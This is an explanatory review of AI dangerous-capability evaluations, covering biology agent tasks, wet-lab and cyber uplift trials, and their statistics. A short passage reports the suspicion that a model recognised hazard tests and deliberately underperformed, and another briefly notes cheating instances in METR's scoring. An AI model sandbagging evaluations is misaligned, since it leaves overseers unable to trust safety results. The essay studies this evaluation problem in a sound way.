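METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it relied little on the time horizon. Publishing only the 11.3-hour figure would have given readers far more confidence than the data supported.

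### Biological tasks and simulated laboratories

Most biological agent tasks are in silico, meaning all the work happens on a computer. SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included three sets of these tasks. In one, ReproBAIT, the agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and must rebuild it. Sol's versions achieved, on average, 82 per cent of the originals' published performance. In another, ABLE, the agent carries out a protein-design project, from retrieving a known structure to checking the finished designs. Sol matched or beat every other model on the tasks it attempted, but refused the highest-level planning steps.

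Because of that refusal, someone else would have to do the planning, so a high average on the remaining steps is little evidence that the released model could run the project alone. The missing step may hardly matter to an expert who already has a plan.

The third set tested whether an agent could get past the screening tools that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The released version of Sol refused. A version without trained refusals usually identified a known method that evaded one commercial screening program, though SecureBio says the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. This is scored as a success on the task, but in a real operation it would be a success only if the attacker could use the result in the next step.

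OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (a safety report that accompanies a model) describes a longer biological task, a simulated laboratory project run by the outside evaluator Sequitur Research (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Without any guidance after the run started, it had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data.

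This is a better test of a long operation than a set of separate tasks, because an early mistake can affect what comes later. But according to the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI doesn't yet have a threshold above which a result would be worrying. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so its results may be some evidence of how much an agent could help a state programme or a professional laboratory, and much weaker evidence of how much it could help a lone amateur.

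A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers didn't know or chose not to model. Olvera gives mundane examples: an incubator runs half a degree too hot, a sample loses viability during a delay, or a novice damages DNA with a pipette. Scientists may not have published how much delay a particular organism can tolerate, which would leave designers without a reliable value to use. People working in secret also can't call a technician when a machine breaks. An agent in a simulation can recover from a programmed mistake without ever facing these problems.

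Robots could make some of them less important. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Robots carried out the experiments and returned the results to the model, while people prepared and loaded the chemicals and supplies. The system produced about 150,000 data points in six months. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient in physical tests. So models can contribute to experiments on real material, but in the robotic project people had already built and equipped the laboratory.

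The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sequitur's biology tests found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra over the previous model, while scores on OpenAI's own biology tests barely changed and SecureBio found both gains and losses. His best explanation is that Astra recognised some of the tests and didn't perform at its best. OpenAI did report more signs of evaluation awareness in Astra than in its predecessor.

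A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different things. A model could get better at running a long experiment without learning more biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a record score on the Vals Science Index, which also has models run experiments on a simulated system. That score fits this explanation, but it is also consistent with a model holding back on hazard tests, since such a model would have no reason to hold back on an ordinary science benchmark. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by giving Astra the same biology questions presented as routine research.

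### Do scoring errors compound?

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors multiply within the evaluation itself. Many agent tests have three stages: someone or something generates the tasks, a simulator plays the user or environment, and a judge scores the result. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

If the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent of it can remain.

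There is good evidence that the individual stages have faults. In one benchmark that Caban discusses, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. In another study, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Caban also surveyed 55 evaluation papers and found that 26, including METR's paper on time horizons, reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. He chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so the proportion doesn't describe the whole field.

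The formula is less well supported. Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. He applies it to five benchmark configurations but can't calculate the total for any of them, because none has a suitable measurement for the judging stage. His complete worked examples use hypothetical numbers. Of the three validities, the first is a distance between two sets of tasks, while the other two measure agreement, so it is unclear what their product measures.

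Errors at different stages can cancel. If an agent would complete 60 per cent of real tasks, an unrealistically difficult simulator might lower its average score to 50 per cent, and a lenient judge might raise it back to the correct 60. Random errors don't cancel like this, but they may do less harm than the formula suggests. If a judge gets 10 per cent of both successes and failures wrong, agents with true success rates of 60 and 40 per cent will score 58 and 42. The gap shrinks by a fifth, but the ranking is still right, and a tester who knows the judge's error rate can recover the true figures.

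Two reviewers of METR's Sol results could agree on every instance of cheating and still get 11.3 hours or over 270, depending on how they counted those instances. Caban similarly points out that automatic scoring rules can give perfectly consistent results and still be wrong. High agreement between judges therefore can't show that a scoring rule suits the question.

Scoring errors do compound when someone multiplies the scores of separate steps. In the earlier example of seven steps that each work half the time, a judge that wrongly passed one failure in ten would make each step appear to work 55 per cent of the time. The calculated chance of completing all seven would then nearly double, from 0.8 to 1.5 per cent. A judge that wrongly failed one success in ten would instead roughly halve the 0.8 per cent.

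## What have trials with human participants found?

Every test described so far measures a model, but most fears concern what a person could do with its help. Uplift trials test this more directly by comparing people who have an AI system with people who don't.

### How an uplift trial works

The group given a chatbot and the comparison group have to be alike at the start. If volunteers could choose whether to use the chatbot, the keenest might choose it and then do better because they worked harder. Researchers therefore assign people at random, which tends to spread enthusiasm, skill and prior knowledge evenly. The comparison group usually has internet access, because an attacker without AI would have it too.

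The researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance and register it publicly. If they instead measure 20 independent outcomes and report any difference that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one such difference even if AI has no effect.

Researchers report uplift as a ratio or a difference, with a 95 per cent confidence interval to show the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If 10 of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 50 succeed with the internet and a model, the difference is ten percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. But the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3, so the model might have tripled the success rate or lowered it.

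### Trials that grade written plans

The early trials graded written plans and answers, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND trial in which 36 people, from novices to experts, planned a biological attack. People with one language model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and people with another model scored slightly higher. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

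At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) studied 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and marked their answers out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

Anthropic has run similar trials on newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. In a later trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview,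 biologists who had a model also scored higher than those without one, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

A plan that earns twice as many marks isn't twice as likely to work, because one missing step can make it fail. The number of plans without a mistake that would make them fail would indicate danger better, though it might be zero in both groups.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

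Even with a perfect plan, a person still has to carry out the laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps with this in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Some had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and they did somewhat better than the others, but ten people are too few to rule out chance. For example, if two groups of five people have five successes between them and AI makes no difference, the AI group will still have at least four of those successes about one time in ten.

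Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

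The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. The researchers gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups.

Participants received goals but no instructions. For the cell culture task, they had to thaw frozen human cells and keep them alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers. They had to find their own procedure and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists then checked whether each sample met a set standard, without knowing which group had produced it.

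The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. Together, these tasks model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless and can't replicate by itself. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five people in the internet group, who didn't have AI (6.6 per cent). The ratio is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

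This is not good evidence that AI held people back. Active Site points out that when so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The results for single tasks are more informative, at least where many people succeeded:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points |
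|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | +4.2 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | +13.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | +6.3 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | +3.8 |

The ratio between the success rates of people with and without AI was largest for measuring RNA, but only 13 people in the whole trial succeeded at that task. The difference in percentage points was largest for cell culture, where the evidence that AI helped is also strongest. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6 per cent of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at cell culture,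 compared with 63 per cent of those without it. Chance would produce a gap that large 2.5 per cent of the time.

The trial also shows why multiplying success rates can mislead. Multiplying the rates for the three core tasks predicts that 2.0 per cent of the AI group and 1.2 per cent of the internet group would complete all three, but 5.2 and 6.6 per cent did. One reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so these two results were linked. People who were good at one hard task were probably also better at the others.

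### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far each person got. They divided every task except pipetting into steps, 22 in all, such as requesting the right materials or submitting DNA for sequencing. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. In its own summary, Active Site counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.

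Being ahead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants must pass each step of a task to reach the next. A group that gets an early lead will tend to stay ahead at later steps even if AI stops helping. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that treats the steps as a sequence. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

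Help with the early steps could matter more to someone who has more than eight weeks. They can't start until they work out what to order, and once they have the right materials, they can keep trying. But if the last step requires a skill that the model can't teach, reaching it sooner won't help much.

In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks to estimate AI's average effect. Their model assumes that people differ in skill, that tasks differ in difficulty and that AI's effects on the tasks are related. The estimate for a task with few successes, such as measuring RNA, can then draw on results from cell culture, which had many.

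In the statistical model, AI makes success at a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval) and an 85.5 per cent probability that it is above 1. So mid-2025 AI models probably helped novices a little, and they are very unlikely to have raised the chance of success at a typical task fivefold or tenfold.

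That upper limit applies to a single task, and gains can multiply over a longer project. But the trial's own workflow showed no sign of a large combined effect. For the three core tasks, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos can show a beginner what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to learn from text.

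Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), which analyzed transcripts from the 2025 trial, still treated trials with more advanced models as future work. There also seems to be no published wet-lab trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists, who could make use of more difficult advice.

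### Biology tasks on a computer

AI helped novices much more in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a collaboration between the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific or technical background. They answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of these two conditions, and each typically completed a single coding or design task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were all also available in the laboratory trial.

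Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5 per cent chance of a correct answer is odds of 1 to 19.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites 4.16 alongside the laboratory results and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This still seems likely after the correction, but the difference is smaller than it looks because the laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, not odds.

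Novices with AI outscored experts with the internet on the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7 per cent to 22.2 per cent) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3 per cent to 31 per cent). Novices with the internet scored 5.1 per cent and 10.4 per cent on these tests, respectively. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts outscored novices with AI (32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent).

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, where people without it scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53 per cent. Both groups had received the published paper that explains the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the need for a model. If so, a model may greatly help people who have to find the right document themselves but hardly help those who already have it.

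The researchers also tested the models without people, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5 per cent, against 42.2 per cent for novices using AI. The novices could have scored higher by copying such a model's answers. Although 83 per cent of them tried to verify the models' output, those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

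The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent on it, compared with 21.1 per cent for the best model alone, although a few participants had found some of the questions online.

The same model can give one novice much more help than another. People could score higher with the same models if they learned when to trust them. But more trust isn't always better. When participants with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. A confident mistake in a laboratory can waste a week's work, which is more serious than losing a mark on a quiz.

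### Cybersecurity

Researchers have also tested whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each running from the first step of an attack to its goal. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

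Most of the estimated effects on completing a chain were statistically insignificant. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

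AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, more people got started with AI, but there was no clear increase in the number who finished. Similar results in such different fields make it more plausible that chatbots of 2025 mainly helped novices get started.

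Safeguards got in the way of some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those refused had to ask at least three more times. But in the computer-based biology study, about 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, though some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

The trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the best models of 2026. A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice and carry it out, so an attack can fail because of the person. AISI has since watched agents complete whole attacks on simulated networks without help. A novice who can start such an agent and point it at a target might not need to understand the attack.

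### What the mismatch shows about the benchmarks

According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But when novices in the laboratory trial had o3 and similar models for eight weeks, there was no clear improvement in how many completed the core tasks. Alongside the trial, the researchers surveyed biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), who on average expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks (Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

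Part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results already appears on written tests. Novices with AI did worse than the models alone on several of these tests, so a model's score overstates how well a typical novice would answer the same questions with its help. The gap widens when people have to do physical work. AI multiplied novices' accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test by more than five, while the best estimate of the multiplier for a typical laboratory task is 1.4. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the need for physical work may not explain the whole difference.

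The molecular cloning result is the hardest to reconcile with benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark. When calculating the sample size, they assumed that AI would raise the success rate at cloning from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. The task included choosing the right pieces of DNA, which requires no manual skill, yet the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

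A likely reason, as noted for the Virology Capabilities Test, is that experts write the questions, while a beginner may leave out a fact that would change the answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a novice could ask a good question, which is a form of construct underrepresentation.

The researchers had assumed that AI would raise the success rate for cell culture by five percentage points, from 53 to 58 per cent, but the observed increase was almost 14 points. Written advice had seemed unlikely to help much with cell culture, because it depends on techniques such as keeping samples sterile, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and AI probably increased that share. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects on cloning and cell culture could be closer together than these estimates. Still,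 the results are a reason not to assume that a model will help people most with the subjects it scores best on.

These findings are strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of how much a novice would gain from a model, but weaker evidence against using benchmarks to decide which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose models that scored 30, 50 and 70 per cent on a virology test multiplied novices' success in the laboratory by 1.1, 1.4 and 2. The test would have good predictive validity, even though the middle score would lead readers to overestimate the help available. The laboratory trial can't show whether such a pattern exists, because participants could switch between models and all the models were among the best of their time. For the same reasons, it can't show whether a low score is reassuring, which a developer needs to know before using a benchmark to rule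 out danger.

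## Do human trials escape the validity problem?

A model's virology score supports the claim that it would help novices only if novices can use what the model knows. Trials with people seem to avoid that assumption, because researchers compare how many participants finish a task with and without a model. If participants are randomly assigned, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model.

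This argument is sound for the people, task and models in the trial, and methodologists would say the trial has internal validity. But someone deciding whether to release a model is worried about attackers, weapons and the newest model. Even a flawlessly run trial can have little external validity, meaning that its result may not carry over to other people, tasks and times.

### A harmless virus in a supplied laboratory

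Participants in Active Site's trial tried to make a harmless virus carrying a gene that makes cells glow green. AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues gave participants the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and caution that the results don't show whether participants could have obtained the materials or set up the laboratory themselves.

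The researchers also kept the tasks separate. They supplied ready-made DNA for the virus task, so participants' mistakes in assembling their own DNA could not spoil their virus. Someone who completed all three core tasks had therefore demonstrated three skills without carrying out a single project from start to finish. Short agentic tasks have the same weakness when testers supply a clean starting point for each step.

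Leaving out the purchase of materials could bias the result in either direction. If AI helps substantially with sourcing, as Olvera believes, the trial understated its benefit. If AI makes no difference to sourcing and half of each group fails at it, the ratio between the groups' success rates stays the same, but AI produces half as many extra successes as in the trial.

Hong and colleagues also had to decide what counted as success. For virus production, they first required 100 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre, then lowered this to 20 billion after the trial to allow for experimental constraints. They made the change before they knew which group had produced which sample, so they could not have used it to favour one group. But the success rates of 12 and 18 per cent for this task depend on the threshold they chose, and a weapon would have its own requirements.

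Cyber trials also rely on stand-ins. The participants studied by Aguirre and colleagues worked through prepared challenges instead of attacking a working organisation.

### Students instead of attackers

Half of the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, and 81 per cent were undergraduates. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. The rules barred them from studying the tasks at home, posting on forums, or using email and messaging. A determined attacker could do all of these things and continue for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

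This doesn't necessarily mean the trial underestimated uplift. More time and effort would probably raise the success rate with or without AI. And an attacker who can question an experienced biologist under an innocent pretext may need a chatbot less than the participants did.

People with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that basic university-level training in biology helps users ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture varied with participants' earlier experience. But 84 per cent of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial had few experienced people in whom a difference could have appeared.

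A trial of trained biologists would be more informative about that group, and it might also give an earlier warning, since they can probably make use of a model's advice before novices can. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR that such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs more oversight. Experts also differ greatly in skill. Researchers could account for that by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, and comparing the two results.

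Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real effects. He emphasises underestimation, because a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Many people are slow to learn what a model can do. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells might have got them better advice. Other companies may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

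Several conditions of the laboratory trial could have biased its estimate of uplift:

| Condition in the trial | Why AI's real effect might be larger | Why it might be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supplied the laboratory and materials | AI may help people choose and buy them | People who got further with AI might never have got that far |
| Eight weeks of four-hour sessions | A head start could turn into more completed tasks | People without AI might catch up |
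| Four hours of training in using AI | Attackers could practise for months | Some attackers would have no training |
| No posting, email or messaging | | Human advisers could replace some of AI's help |
| Safety classifiers switched off | | Safeguards would block some requests |
| Models from mid-2025 | Newer models may give better advice | |

The trial didn't vary any of these conditions, so we can't tell whether together they make its result too high or too low. The age of the models is the condition most likely to matter more over time.

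### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of people, the size of the effect and the success rate without AI. A standard approximation gives the success rate that the AI group would need:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI, *p*₂ is the rate with it and *n* is the number of people in each group. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With 76 people per group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completing the core tasks, *p*₂ is about 20 per cent. AI would therefore have had to roughly triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80 per cent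 chance of detecting the improvement.

The trial would usually have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to 12.4 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to 17.5 per cent. By the approximation above, a trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself, to 13.2 per cent.

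Based on expert advice and pilot testing, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than they had assumed.

"We found no significant effect" is therefore a much weaker claim than "there is no effect". The results (four completions with AI and five without) are about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as they are if it doubles the odds of completion. Someone who first thought those two possibilities equally likely should now be about 70 per cent confident that AI had no effect, up from 50. The remaining 30 per cent chance that AI doubles the odds of making a virus would still worry most people.

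The trial is much stronger evidence against a large effect. If AI had raised the completion rate to the 27 per cent that forecasters expected, a trial of this size would have detected the rise about 97 per cent of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says that the data give some confidence that AI didn't have a large effect, but that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results, which seems reasonable.

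Earlier trials had even less statistical power. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, RAND's early trial of attack planning compared only 15 teams. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in plan quality at least as large as the observed one 64 per cent of the time. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether AI had a modest effect.

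Some researchers would give up on significance tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is good advice for a study of ten people, which could not give a reliable answer anyway. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of how large the effect is, which a description of people's behaviour won't provide.

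### How participants in the AI group failed

Description proved valuable for the Active Site trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis based on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on molecular cloning, the task in which AI had seemed least useful.

Participants had to assemble two circular pieces of DNA, each from two of the 17 fragments the researchers supplied. They could choose the fragments and a joining method by comparing sequences on a computer before carrying out the reaction at the bench.

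Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 made both pieces of DNA correctly. By that count, the other 44 had the right materials and still failed, which made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. Under that rule, a participant who ordered every fragment would presumably have counted as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked which fragments people used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four had used the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, instead of 56.

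The success rate therefore rises from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29) when only people with a workable plan are counted. The other 27 people who requested materials would have failed however good their practical skills were. The original measure recorded what people asked for, which was a poor proxy for what they had understood, although readers took it to show that.

This weakens a popular explanation of the trial, that AI didn't help because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. It also supports the claim in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026; also published by SecureBio) that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so the practical work, or something else at that stage, remained a serious obstacle.

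The reanalysis can't show that better advice would have produced more successes. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, in which case 41 per cent is too high an estimate for everyone else.

Suppose all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 32 per cent, would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. AI would have made success about 1.75 times as likely. In the actual trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

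Better advice on cloning would have had a more limited effect on the trial's main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. That also required producing the virus, and only 14 people with AI did so. If all 14 had succeeded at cloning, the AI group's completion rate would have been 18 per cent, though it could have been higher if solving the cloning task early had given people more time for the virus. A rate of 18 per cent is nearly three times the internet group's 6.6 per cent, but a trial of this size would miss an effect that large about a quarter of the time.

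The comparison between the groups hasn't changed either. The recoding covers only the AI group, so we don't know how many people in the internet group used the wrong fragments. If the same share of them did, the models' mistakes may have put the AI group at little disadvantage relative to the internet group. Recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way would show whether the shares match.

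### Trials of models that are soon replaced

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, especially because novices often write bad prompts.

But the conclusion relies on judging a model's advice and assuming that people would benefit from it, which is the inference the trial was supposed to make unnecessary. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan cloning experiments, has the same limitation. According to its developers, it doesn't measure whether models improve results in the lab. The simulator also reports only the first error that would stop an experiment, so it can't show whether the later steps would have worked. The notebooks of the people who used the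 wrong fragments can't show this either.

Developers release new models faster than researchers can run trials. Righetti says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. A team of four worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. The published result therefore averages over a changing set of models, which participants used in whatever mix they liked.

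Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, partly to check the benchmarks that companies use between trials. He thinks cost is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials well. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use an additional model is straightforward.

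The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers helps attackers more than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. Righetti accepts that the proposal doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse, or for cases where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent systems for blocking weapons-related requests probably took months to build.

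### Beam and the choice of comparison

Releasing an open-weight model is hard to reverse because people can keep the copies they download. Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, ran a small trial to help assess the biological risk of releasing it. The trial's design illustrates two further problems, grading written plans and choosing what to compare a model with.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which 20 people with no background in science or technology had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another developer. They could rely only on their assigned model. An expert checked each plan for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. These made up 80 per cent of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got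 through the sequence of stages.

If the 14 elements carried equal weight, a plan with 13 of them would score at least 74 out of 100 while lacking something the experts thought it needed. The people who designed the scoring also deliberately left out several key elements so that the marking scheme wouldn't help an attacker. That was sensible, but it means even a perfect score might not indicate a workable plan.

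The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but most of the gap comes from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory and that the results may not apply to other pathogens. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The 17 scores of zero provide some support for this. People with only the internet could not have scored lower, so these 17 gained nothing the scale could measure.

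The groups are too small to support the conclusion for people who use a model unusually well. If one in five Beam users could write a plan as good as the best one in the trial, a group of ten would still include no such user about 11 per cent of the time. An attacker also needs only one good plan, so the best score in each group may matter more than the average. Ten people are too few to estimate that best score.

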